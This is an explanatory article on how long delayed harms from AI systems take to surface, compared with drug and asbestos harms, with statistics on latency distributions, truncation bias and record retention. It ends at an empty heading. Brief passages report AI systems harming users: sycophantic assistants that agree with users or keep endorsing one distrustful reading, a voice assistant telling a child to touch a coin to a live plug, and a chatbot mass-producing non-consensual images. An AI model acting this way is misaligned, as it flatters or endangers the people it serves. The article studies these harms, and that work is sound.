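# How Long Delayed Harms from AI Take to Surface, and How Long the Records Must Last

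## What a delayed harm is, and the steps from use to attribution

A delayed harm begins, or becomes noticeable, long after the exposure that contributed to it. Exposure means a person's or institution's contact with a substance, a drug or an AI system, including which one, when, how much and for how long. For example, in the mid-twentieth century doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women, and some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer in their teens and twenties.

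Whether AI produces harms of this kind is an open question and hard to study. Chatbots, coding assistants and programs that score people for loans or medical care reached mass use quickly, and the companies running them often delete their records after a set period. If a harm takes five years to surface and the records last one year, investigators will have no records to check a complaint against.

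### From first use to a response

Six steps lead from contact with a product to somebody doing something about it.

| Step | What happens | Interval since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | A person or institution uses the system, or someone else uses it on them | (start) |
| Onset | The harm begins in that person | Latency |
| Recognition | Someone suspects the product | Recognition delay |
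| Signal | Evidence of a possible new causal link becomes strong enough to justify an investigation, though it is not proof | Signal delay |
| Attribution | Investigators establish that the exposure causes the harm in general, that it did so in a given case, and who answers for it | Attribution delay |
| Action | A developer, regulator or court responds with a warning, a redesign, a withdrawal or compensation | Response delay |

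In an invented example, a trainee starts relying on a writing assistant and two years later can no longer draft a report unaided. Her employer links this to the assistant after another year. It takes a further year for enough similar accounts to accumulate to interest a research group, three years to complete the studies, and six months to issue new guidance. Of those seven and a half years, only the first two are latency, and the rest were spent noticing, reporting and proving the harm and deciding how to respond.

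These intervals have different remedies. Monitoring can shorten the recognition and signal delays somewhat, but it cannot make a harm begin sooner. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) describes software that sorts public social media posts about AI into types of harm, so that researchers do not have to wait for press reports or the next revision of an expert list. They must still wait for people to post, and people will not post about a harm until they have connected it with the product.

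Real cases do not always follow the order in the table. A regulator may act as a precaution before attribution. A statistician may spot a rise in some illness before any patient suspects anything, in which case recognition and signal occur together.

### Delayed and diffuse

A diffuse harm is a small increase, spread over many people, in something that also happens without the exposure. A harm can be delayed, diffuse or both, since delay concerns when it occurs and diffuseness concerns how hard it is to detect.

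Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, appears decades after a worker breathes asbestos dust. It is so rare otherwise that a single case points to asbestos, so the harm is delayed but recognisable. Combined hormone therapy for the menopause slightly raises the risk of breast cancer after years of use. That harm is both delayed and diffuse, because breast cancer is common anyway and the tumour doesn't show what caused it. An older antihistamine that makes drivers drowsy can cause a crash the same day, but the crash looks like any other. If ten drivers in a thousand would have crashed in a year anyway and the drug raises that to eleven, nobody can tell which crash the drug caused. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes a voice assistant that in December 2021 told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Had the child obeyed, the injury would have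 been immediate and its cause obvious.

For diffuse harms, a count of cases means little unless it is compared with the amount of use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives the example of self-harm involving conversational AI. Estimated incidents rose between two periods, but estimated use rose considerably faster, so harm per use appears to have fallen. Although these estimates rest on public data and some expert judgement, the example shows that reports can increase while a product gets safer. A shrinking user base could likewise hide an increase in harm per use.

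### Harm by accumulation

Accumulative harm from AI would come from a pattern of use in which each output is acceptable, much as a noisy workshop can ruin a worker's hearing though no single shift does. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, attribute the risk to the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of exchanges between user and system. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. But over many sessions the replies endorse the same interpretation, in wording fitted to what the person accepted before, and the person finds it harder to consider others. They present this as a scenario to test and do not claim to have observed it.

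Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Affective AI Safety* that when harm comes from prolonged exposure, a reviewer checking outputs one by one may find none to flag. Their precedent is a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had served more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. The case is an imperfect fit, since a moderator might well have objected to many of those pieces individually.

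Incident rules have a similar gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding cases up, whereas the European Union's DORA rules require financial firms to group computer incidents that share a root cause. Such grouping adds up harm across people, rather than harm that builds up within one person. The paper's example is the Grok chatbot, which at its peak generated roughly 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each victim's injury was immediate, and the number of images made the total harm far graver than the harm from any one image.

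People also learn and receive support through repetition, so a long history of use does not by itself prove harm. Li and colleagues accept this and ask assessors to specify the adverse outcome, then examine its relation to AI use. They also concede that the outcome can cause the use. For example, a person who grows more isolated while using a chatbot may be using it because of the isolation.

### Which AI harms could be slow

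Researchers have proposed a number of candidates, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

**Faults in AI-written code** are the best documented, because version-control software dates every change. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) ran automatic checkers on code before and after about 302,600 changes that AI assistants had made to 6,299 public software projects, then looked for the same faults in the latest version. Of the 464,900 faults it could track, 22.7% were still there. The share was 22.8% among faults more than nine months old, which suggests that developers tend to fix a fault early or leave it alone. Most of the faults (89.3%) make a program harder to maintain without breaking it. The security faults are more worrying, because the assistants introduced about one and a half times as many as they removed. The study covers only AI-made changes, so it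 gives no comparison rate for human programmers.

A fault becomes a harm only at onset, when the program fails or an attacker gets in, perhaps years later. Georgia Tech's April 2026 report *Bad Vibes* counts 74 publicly listed vulnerabilities, 14 of them critical, that the university's researchers had traced to AI coding tools. They can trace a vulnerability this way only if the tool left its signature in the project's history.

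The evidence on **loss of skill** conflicts. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics adopted AI polyp detection. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects critics' objections that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly, although a loss of skill would be expected to reduce it.

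A Norwegian trial then found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before, during and after AI use. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed. The confidence interval runs from a 24% drop in the odds of finding one to a 12% rise, so a modest loss is still possible.

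*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 people, in which some participants had an AI helper for 10 to 15 minutes before it was removed. In the better-controlled of two experiments on fractions, those participants then solved 71% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the others. The experiments do not show whether this drop fades by the next morning or grows over a career. Surveys that link heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking do not settle this either, because cross-sectional evidence does not establish that anyone's skill declined, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) acknowledges. People still learning their trade may be most at risk, but Williams and Scurrell found no systematic evidence about them.

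**Dependence** has been studied over a year, but the evidence is fragile. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Heavy users tended to stay heavy users, and sustained engagement went with lower well-being. The associations from early use through later use to well-being are tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale. Later use and later well-being were also measured in the same survey, so unhappy people turning to chatbots could account for part of the pattern. Short trials have found less. Li and colleagues report that a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use found no significant effect of the assigned conditions, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which word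 games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. Continued use is therefore documented, but the idea that it amounts to a dependence that does lasting damage remains conjecture.

**Biased decisions** are well documented individually. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) cites the best-known example, in which health systems used patients' past costs as a stand-in for need. Groups with poorer access to care cost less to treat, so their scores make them look healthier than they are. The delayed harm would be a loop in which a low score leads to less care, which lowers costs and produces another low score the next year. That is a reasonable fear, but confirming it would mean following the same patients through many rounds of scoring.

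The evidence is weakest for **shifts in belief**. The closest experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), ran for three weeks and had people discuss personal problems with either an AI that agreed with them or a neutral one. Those with the agreeable AI rated their real social contacts slightly lower, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They were no more certain of their own views and no less intellectually humble, so a slow drift in what people believe is still a hypothesis.

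### Two clocks

Latency is measured from when a person is first exposed, which can be long after the product's launch. Knowing that a product has been out for three years and nothing has happened therefore doesn't tell us how long its users have been exposed. Suppose a chatbot's user base doubles every year and nobody leaves. Three years after launch, half of its users have had it for less than a year, and only a quarter have had it for two years or more. A harm that takes two years from first use to appear could so far have appeared only in that quarter.

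Late discovery can also be mistaken for long latency. A reaction that occurs within a week of first use, but in only one user in a million, may go unnoticed until ten years after launch, even though its latency is at most a week.

Published studies measure time from different starting points. The Polish colonoscopy comparison counts from when the clinics adopted the AI, whereas the Norwegian trial moved each doctor through the phases individually. The 12 months in the Character.AI study run from the first survey, when participants were already users, so the figure measures neither time since launch nor time since first exposure. Even when time is measured separately for each person, the count can start at the first exposure or the last, and for someone who used a system for five years, that choice changes the result by five years. Latency also varies from person to person, so any single figure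 for it is a simplification.

### Why drugs and workplaces

Williams and Scurrell call drug surveillance after approval the closest analogue to tracking slow harms from AI, which they say "surface slowly and attribute poorly". Drugs and industrial materials are useful comparisons because they reached large populations, prescriptions and employment files often show who was exposed and when, and enough time has passed to date most of the six steps. Unlike a short course of tablets, workplace exposure can be low and repeated over years, and the disease often appears after the worker has left and the firm has closed.

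The comparison has limits because a tablet contains the same molecule for decades, while AI systems change every few months. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, notes that a developer can alter the model, its persona, its memory, and the threshold at which it intervenes while the customer keeps using what looks like the same assistant. If the model changes every four months, someone who uses one chatbot for ten years is exposed to thirty different systems, and a record that gives only the brand name will not distinguish them.

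The harms also do not have to be biological. Cancer has a minimum latency because a tumour needs time to grow. No comparable process sets a minimum for the harm from a bad habit, an unfair refusal or a flaw in a program, so the decades that asbestos took cannot be used to forecast the latency of harms from AI. The intervals after onset are a better guide, because they depend on whether people report what happened to them, whether anyone kept the records, and how willing a profession is to suspect a product it uses every day.

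## Latency as a distribution, and why early cases mislead

Latency can vary widely between people who had the same exposure. *Twenty-seven year surveillance of blood transfusion recipients infected with HIV-1* reports on people in Hebei, a province in northern China, who caught HIV from blood transfusions. Of these, 191 fell ill without having had antiviral treatment first. The earliest fell ill 13 months after the transfusion and the latest after 263 months, almost 22 years. The mean was 115 months, or about nine and a half years. If a hospital had relied on that mean and discarded its transfusion records after ten years, it could not have traced the later cases.

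Describing such a spread takes several numbers. Half of the eventual cases have appeared by the median latency, and 95% have appeared by the 95th percentile. F(t) is the share of eventual cases that appear within t years of exposure, and the density f(t) shows how concentrated cases are around time t. The hazard, f(t) / (1 − F(t)), is the rate at which the harm appears at time t among people who will eventually suffer it but have not yet done so.

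### Induction period and latent period

Most published latencies combine two periods. The induction period runs from exposure to the start of the disease, and the latent period runs from the start of the disease to its detection. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman drew this distinction in a 1981 paper. Latency up to the onset of harm is only the induction period, and the latent period is the first part of the recognition delay. Suppose an attacker breaks into a program two years after a company installs faulty AI-written code, and the company discovers the intrusion eight months later. The induction period is two years and the latent period is eight months.

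Few medical studies can separate the time a disease takes to develop from the time it then goes undetected. *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use* notes that cancer researchers usually add the two together and call the total "latency". Huh, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Disease Latency according to Asbestos Exposure Characteristics*, also measure latency from first exposure to diagnosis. Better detection can therefore shorten the recorded latency even if the disease develops no faster. Klebe, Hocking and colleagues (2021), in *The Significance of Short Latency in Mesothelioma for Attribution of Causation*, expect this to happen with mesothelioma, because pathologists can now sometimes identify it five or more years before it becomes invasive.

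Rothman also saw that latency is hard to define. *In search of induction and latency periods* restates his argument that an illness may have several causes, none of which is enough alone. One cause of a tumour may have acted thirty years before the disease began and another only two, so the same tumour has a different induction period for each cause. Rothman advised trying a range of plausible periods to see whether the conclusion changes.

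Whether to measure latency from first or last exposure also depends on the mechanism. Armitage and Doll's *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* discusses workers with bladder cancer from industrial chemicals. The time from first exposure to tumour was about the same however long the men had worked with the chemicals. That makes sense if the chemical causes the first of a series of changes in the cell, because the first few years of exposure then do most of the damage. Time since last exposure would therefore be a poor guide to when such a tumour will appear.

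Nobody knows which day's exposure matters for a person who uses a chatbot every day. Britton and Scalia Tomba (2018), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, examine the same problem for infections. Assuming that the earliest possible exposure caused the infection makes the delay too long, and assuming the latest did makes it too short. Including only people with one possible exposure also biases the estimate, because someone with a long incubation period has more time to meet a second infected person, which excludes them from the sample. In their calculation for Ebola, this restriction lowers the mean incubation period from 11.4 days to 8.1.

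### Lognormal, gamma and Weibull shapes

A latency curve usually rises quickly and then trails off in a long right-hand tail. Three mathematical families are in common use for it.

In a **lognormal** distribution, the logarithm of the latency follows a bell curve. Nishiura (2007), in *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*, credits the epidemiologist Philip Sartwell with finding that the incubation periods of acute infections tend to follow this distribution. Sartwell summarised each disease by a median and a "dispersion factor". About two-thirds of cases fall between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. Nishiura's fitted curves imply a median of 11.8 days and a factor of 1.3 for measles, compared with 10.7 days and 1.6 for polio. Polio has the shorter median but the longer tail, since its 95th percentile is about 22 days and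 that of measles is 19.

Incubation times should be roughly lognormal if a microbe multiplies exponentially, at a rate that varies from person to person, and symptoms begin once it reaches a fixed level. A Japanese study that Nishiura describes found 61 of 86 outbreaks compatible with a lognormal distribution. This reasoning does not apply to AIDS or prion diseases, where onset depends on a far more complicated chain of events, and it would be hard to extend to harms such as a lost skill or an unfair credit score.

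A **gamma** distribution arises when a harm needs several steps in a row, each taking a random time. In the simplest case, its shape parameter is the number of steps, its scale parameter is the average time per step, and its mean is the product of the two.

In a Weibull distribution, the hazard changes as a power of time. It rises if the shape parameter is above 1, falls if it is below 1 and stays constant if it is 1. Some drug-safety analysts use this property to look for signals. Cancer is one reason to expect a rising hazard. Armitage and Doll found that cancer mortality rose with roughly the sixth power of age between about 25 and 74, as it would if a cell had to pass through seven stages to become cancerous. They warned that fewer stages, or another mechanism, could produce the same curve.

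### Why retention depends on the slowest cases

In an invented example, a harm's latency follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 5 years. The harm might surface only after a professional loses a skill through disuse and then meets a situation that demands it, with each step taking five years on average. The mean latency is 10 years and the median 8.4, but the 95th percentile is 23.7 years and the 99th about 33. The hazard rises from about 3% a year after one year to 10% after five and 16% after twenty.

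If a company keeps each exposure record for ten years, which is the mean latency, it will have deleted the record before the harm appears in 41% of cases. That share rises to 74% if it keeps records for five years, and to 98% if it keeps them for one. To still have the record at onset in 95% of cases, the company would need to keep it for nearly 24 years, and longer still to allow for delays in recognition and attribution. A company therefore has to base its retention period on the share of cases it decides to cover, not on the mean latency.

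### How growth favours short latencies

The upper tail is also the hardest part of the latency distribution to observe while use of a product is growing. Suppose new exposures grow at a steady rate r, so their number at time s, in years, is proportional to exp(rs). With r = 0.69, they double every year, because exp(0.69) is about 2.

Someone whose harm appears today after a latency of t years began using the product t years ago, when new exposures ran at only exp(−rt) times today's level. The number of today's cases with that latency is therefore proportional to f(t), the natural frequency of the latency, multiplied by exp(−rt), the relative number of people who started at the right time. Dividing by M, the total of this product over all latencies, makes the shares add up to one:

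g(t) = f(t) × exp(−rt) ÷ M

Here g(t) is the density of the latencies an investigator sees in new cases. Britton and Scalia Tomba give the equivalent formula for the time between a person's infection and their infector's. They also show that a gamma distribution keeps its shape parameter under this weighting, while its rate (one divided by the scale) increases by r.

For the invented harm, the true rate is 1/5, or 0.2 a year. Yearly doubling raises it to 0.89, so the mean latency of the cases appearing now is 2 ÷ 0.89, or about 2.2 years, although the true mean is still 10 years.

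| Latency | Share of all eventual cases | Share of cases appearing now |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 6% | 53% |
| 2 to 5 years | 20% | 40% |
| 5 to 10 years | 33% | 6% |
| 10 to 20 years | 31% | 0.1% |
| Over 20 years | 9% | Practically none |

Of the cases appearing now, 95% have a latency below 5.3 years. A developer who therefore kept records for 5.3 years would still have the record at onset in only 29% of all eventual cases.

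Waiting does not help while the doubling continues, because each year brings a new and larger group of recent users whose quick cases outnumber the slow ones from earlier years. Slower growth reduces the bias but does not remove it. At 10% growth a year, the average latency of new cases would be 6.8 years. The error reverses when use declines. If new exposures fell by a tenth each year, the average would be 21 years, because most cases would come from the larger groups exposed in earlier years. The bias also depends on how much latencies vary. If every case took exactly ten years, growth would change the number of cases but not their average latency.

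### The estimates for AIDS

Early research on AIDS had the same problem. Researchers could not date most patients' infections, but for people who had caught HIV from donated blood, they could use the date of the transfusion. A United States registry held 494 such cases. According to *Smoothing methods to estimate the hazard rate under double truncation* (2021), 295 of them had consistent data and an infection that investigators could trace to one transfusion or a short series.

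The registry was missing some long latencies and some short ones. A person who had received infected blood three years before it closed could enter only by falling ill within those three years. The data therefore exclude anyone whose harm came after the closing date, which statisticians call right truncation. The registry also lacked cases from before 1982, when HIV was still unknown, so it missed some people who had fallen ill quickly after an early infection. Losing short latencies makes the estimate too long. *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* finds an error of this sort in early work on COVID-19, which used travellers who developed symptoms only after leaving Wuhan. Ignoring this selection added several days to the estimated median.

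By 1987, published estimates of the mean incubation period of AIDS ranged from 4.5 years, with wide confidence limits, to 15 years, from a rougher method. In *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*, Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987) reanalysed transfusion cases by age and estimated a mean of 8.23 years for people infected at ages 5 to 59, 1.97 years for children under five, and 5.50 years for people aged 60 and over. Growth bias cannot explain all of the difference between 4.5 and 8.23 years, because the higher figure excludes the youngest and oldest patients, who fell ill sooner.

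Other data supported the longer figure. Lui, Darrow and Rutherford (1988), in *A model-based estimate of the mean incubation period for AIDS*, estimated 7.8 years from 84 homosexual and bisexual men whose year of infection was known, though the 90% interval ran from 4.2 to 15 years. Downs, Ancelle-Park and colleagues (1991) put the median for adult transfusion cases in Europe at 6.5 to 11 years, depending partly on whether they assumed a Weibull or a gamma curve. The Hebei mean may be slightly low even after decades of observation, because it covers only the 191 people who had fallen ill, out of 212 under observation without prior treatment.

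### Correcting for the missing cases

There are two main ways to correct the estimate. The first adjusts each case for the time available for harm to appear. If a person began using a product three years before the analysis and suffered harm after two, the analyst divides f(2) by F(3) to find how likely a two-year latency was, given that it had to be under three. The analyst does the same for every other case, using its own window, and chooses the curve that makes the whole set of observed latencies most probable.

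The second method corrects for growth directly. In the invented example, an analyst fits a gamma curve to the current cases, finds a rate of 0.89, and subtracts the growth rate of 0.69 to recover the true rate of 0.2. This works only if the growth rate is accurate. Use in the example doubles every year, but an analyst who thought it was growing by 82% a year would estimate a mean latency of 6.8 years, and one who thought it was growing by 112% would estimate 14 years.

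Estimates from real data are just as sensitive. Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review the statistical methods and apply them to 304 people in the UK who had died with COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. In this sample, the time from first symptoms to death averaged 7.1 days. The corrected mean, using a gamma curve, was 19 days when they estimated the epidemic's growth rate from the data and 36 days when they took a slightly higher rate from earlier research. Only 2% of the sample survived more than 30 days after symptoms began, but the corrected estimates of that share ranged from 21% to 88% across all the curves and methods.

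The error in the tail can be large even when the error in the mean is modest. In *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*, correcting 65 early COVID-19 cases for truncation raised the mean incubation period from 3.49 to 4.69 days. The estimated chance of symptoms starting after day 14 rose about twelvefold, from 0.06% to 0.75%, and the quarantine needed to cover 99% of cases rose from 10 to 14 days.

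Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, report that ignoring truncation in a fast-growing epidemic can halve the estimated mean delay. They advise analysts to compare several curves and to publish upper percentiles along with the average. They also warn against applying the truncation and growth corrections together, because both compensate for the same missing cases and the combined correction is too large.

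Drug-safety reports have the same bias. Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, studied 64 French patients who developed lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, after taking anti-TNF drugs for conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis. The uncorrected average time from first treatment to lymphoma was 135 weeks. After correction, the mean was 193 weeks with a Weibull curve and 581 weeks with an exponential curve, which assumes that the risk stays constant over time. The confidence interval for the exponential estimate ran from 264 to 7,528 weeks, or more than 140 years. In their simulations, collecting 500 cases instead of 100 made the corrected estimates much more accurate but left the error in the uncorrected ones almost unchanged.

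The Weibull curve fitted the lymphoma cases best and implied that 98% of eventual cases would fall within the longest observation window, 529 weeks. This gives some reason to prefer the lower figure, but Leroy and colleagues could check the fit only inside that window, and their exponential curve put just 60% of cases there.

### What a list of cases cannot reveal

Cases alone cannot show **how many harms have yet to appear** without an assumption about the shape of the tail. Seaman and colleagues prove that a sample of this kind determines the curve only up to a constant multiplier. If the longest window is six years, the data can show how latencies under six years compare with one another, but not whether those latencies make up nearly all the eventual cases or one in a thousand. A good fit to the early part doesn't rule out a second group of people with far longer delays. Their example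 is gravely ill patients kept alive on ventilators.

If the curve and the growth rate are both known, the calculation is easy. Britton and Scalia Tomba show that for a gamma distribution the share of harms already visible, among everyone exposed so far who will eventually be harmed, approaches

(1 ÷ (1 + r × mean ÷ shape))^shape

For the invented harm with yearly doubling, the formula gives 5%. A hundred cases today would mean about 1,900 more to come among people who have already used the product. An analyst who mistook the observed mean delay of 2.2 years for the true mean would expect only about 215 more. In Britton and Scalia Tomba's simulated Ebola outbreaks, an average of 70% of infections had been reported, almost exactly as the formula predicted, but the researchers had chosen the delay curve themselves.

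A case list also can't show **how many people died or left** before the harm appeared. *Blood Transfusion and Spread of Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease* models the human form of mad cow disease with a mean incubation period of 16 years. Transfusion patients have a raised death rate, mostly in the first two years after the transfusion, so many infected patients would die of something else before they showed symptoms. Users of an AI system can also leave by closing an account or changing jobs. Unlike people who die first, they may still suffer the delayed harm, but in a place where nobody connects it with the system.

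Departures distort observed latency in the same way as growth. If people drop out of view at a steady rate c, regardless of their eventual latency, the observed curve is f(t) × exp(−(r + c)t), rescaled, and we cannot separate r from c using the cases alone. For the invented harm with no growth, if c is 0.1, roughly one person in ten disappears each year. The recorded cases would then average 6.7 years instead of 10, and 56% of the people due to suffer the harm would drop out of view before it appeared.

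Investigators can avoid being misled by early cases if they start with a list of exposed people and follow them forward. They then know who has not yet been harmed and how long each person has gone without harm, and standard survival statistics can use that information. The list must be kept for longer than the latencies it is meant to measure. People recall recent exposures more precisely than old ones, and *Two biases in incubation time estimation related to exposure* found in simulations that keeping only the cases with well-dated exposures lowered the estimated median incubation time, and lowered the 95th percentile even more. Deleting old exposure records has a similar effect. If a company erases them after two years and nobody else has a copy, every latency that investigators can measure from its records will be under two years, which will make a two-year retention period seem long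 enough.

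## How long drug harms took to be recognised

Researchers can measure delays in recognising drug harms across decades of cases, because they can usually find the year a medicine went on sale, the year a doctor first published a suspected reaction, and the year a regulator or manufacturer acted. They seldom know when each patient first took the drug or fell ill, so most published figures measure the delay from launch.

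### Withdrawn drugs

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers prescription products withdrawn because of a suspected reaction, almost all between 1953 and 2013. The researchers found these products by searching World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites, textbooks and medical databases. For each product, they looked up the launch year, the earliest published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. The table gives the median number of years, with the range for the middle half of products in brackets.

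| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report | 8 (2–20) | 4 (1–10) |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 (1–15) | 3 (0–8) |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 (6–34) | 10 (3–19) |

The first two medians do not add up to the third, because each median can come from a different product. The delays vary widely even among the newer products, a quarter of which had been on sale for ten years or more before anyone published a report of the reaction.

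Drugs whose adverse reactions were reported early stayed on the market about as long after the first report as other drugs did. The total time from launch to withdrawal has shortened over the decades, mainly because first reports now come sooner. Some of this shortening is an artefact of right truncation, because the search ended in 2014 and a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within nine years.

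For 71% of the withdrawn products, the best evidence available was case reports, in which doctors describe what happened to individual patients. The share was 85% for products launched in the 1950s and 35% for those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group has only 26 products. Researchers rarely follow up such reports. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) cites a check on 63 suspected reactions that medical journals had described in 1997. Nobody had evaluated 52 of them in detail, and controlled studies supported only three. Many drugs were therefore withdrawn before anyone had established that they caused the reaction, and some may not have caused it.

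Withdrawal was often slow even after deaths were reported. The 2015 study covers 95 drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 47% took more than two years, and this delay has not shortened in six decades.

Measuring the delay only up to the first withdrawal also understates it for patients in other countries. Of the 462 products, 179 were withdrawn in only one country. Even when several countries act, they may do so at different times or in different ways. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole dates from 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974, and Sweden brought it back in 1995 before withdrawing it again in 1999. Other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

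### Following every approved drug

To find out how many drugs cause safety problems, researchers have to follow every drug a regulator approved in a given period, not only those later withdrawn.

Lasser, Allen and colleagues (2002), in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications*, studied 548 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched 26 annual volumes of a standard compendium of drug labels for new black box warnings, which mark the most serious risks. By 2000, 56 of the drugs (10.2%) had acquired such a warning or left the market. Many of the others had been on sale for only a few years. Using survival statistics to allow for this, the researchers estimated a 20% chance of a warning or withdrawal over 25 years. Half of the warnings and withdrawals combined came within seven years of a drug's introduction,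 and half of the withdrawals came within two.

The two-year figure is far below the ten years in the worldwide collection, largely because the samples differ. Lasser and colleagues studied only new drugs in one country, and none had been on sale for more than 25 years. When Onakpoya and colleagues restricted their worldwide data to 1990–2009, the median fell from ten years to three.

Warnings could also spread slowly between similar drugs. Timolol, metoprolol and atenolol are beta-blockers, used for heart disease and high blood pressure, and stopping them abruptly can make coronary disease worse. Lasser and colleagues found that their labels gained a warning about this in 1983, 1985 and 1987 respectively, while three other beta-blockers had no such warning.

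*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs approved in the next decade, from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, 71 of them (32%) had been withdrawn for safety reasons, gained a boxed warning or prompted an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first such event was 4.2 years, and the middle half fell between 2.5 and 6.0 years. After adjustment for other characteristics, psychiatric drugs had almost four times the event rate of other drugs.

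Many drug harms surface only after approval, partly because the trials before approval are small and short. KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* reports earlier findings by the same research group that most of the pivotal trials had fewer than 1,000 patients and lasted six months or less. If a reaction affects one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives the drug to 1,000 people has only an 18% chance of including at least one case. A six-month trial also cannot detect a harm that begins in the ninth month.

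### Drugs approved since 2010

Delays were shorter for some recently approved drugs. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) examined whether a 2007 law that strengthened the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale had made a difference. They followed 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019 until the end of 2024, and found safety actions for 130 of them (23.2%). Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median delay fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years after it. That comparison excludes drugs whose first action came later, and across all the drugs, the difference in time to first action could have been due to chance.

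Drugs for rare diseases took about eight times as long as other drugs to reach a first action, though the confidence interval runs from two to 28 times. The researchers think this reflects how hard it is to detect a problem when few patients use a drug, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

The measured delay also depends on which event counts as recognition. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved by a faster route from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years (middle half 1.3 to 3.8). But these actions included ordinary label warnings, and only six drugs gained a boxed warning and only two left the market for safety reasons. Actions were more common where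 the FDA had made safety analyses part of the confirmatory studies it required (12 of 13 drugs, compared with 24 of 39). The analyses may have uncovered more harm, or the FDA may have required them for drugs it already had doubts about.

Some disastrous drug harms took many years to be recognised. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 drugs and one device, each with sales above $1 billion and either very large settlements or more than 1,000 injured patients. The median time from approval to a clinician's published report was 7.5 years (middle half 3 to 13). For the 13 drugs that then received a warning, it took another 7.5 years. The researchers chose these products from cases that they and their collaborators knew, so the figures do not describe drugs in general, but they do show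 that widespread use does not guarantee early recognition. Disclosure was an obstacle as well as detection, since the manufacturers of four of the drugs paid criminal fines for failing to inform the FDA and doctors about the reactions.

### Harms that involve the user's behaviour

*Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) traced 25 diet drugs that left the market between 1964 and 2009. The median time from launch to the first report of harm was ten years, and the middle half ranged from 3 to 20. Heart damage took 5.5 years to appear in the literature, while abuse or dependence took 15. The median time from first report to withdrawal was six months for heart damage and seven years for abuse.

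These groups are small, with eight and 13 drugs, and many of the abused drugs date from the 1940s and 1950s, when reports of any kind were slower. Yet the gap remains among drugs launched in the 1960s. The first reports of heart damage from aminorex and cloforex came after five and two years, whereas those of abuse for the four drugs withdrawn over it came after 18 to 31 years. Exceptions include benfluorex, which went on sale in 1976 and whose damage to heart valves was first reported in the literature 27 years later.

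In a 2015 study, Onakpoya and colleagues found that drugs were withdrawn an average of 13 years after the first reported death when the deaths were due to overdose, compared with four years when patients had died at normal doses. Doctors and regulators may find it easier to blame the patient for an overdose. If so, the response to AI harms that arise through a person's own habits could be just as slow.

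### Diethylstilbestrol

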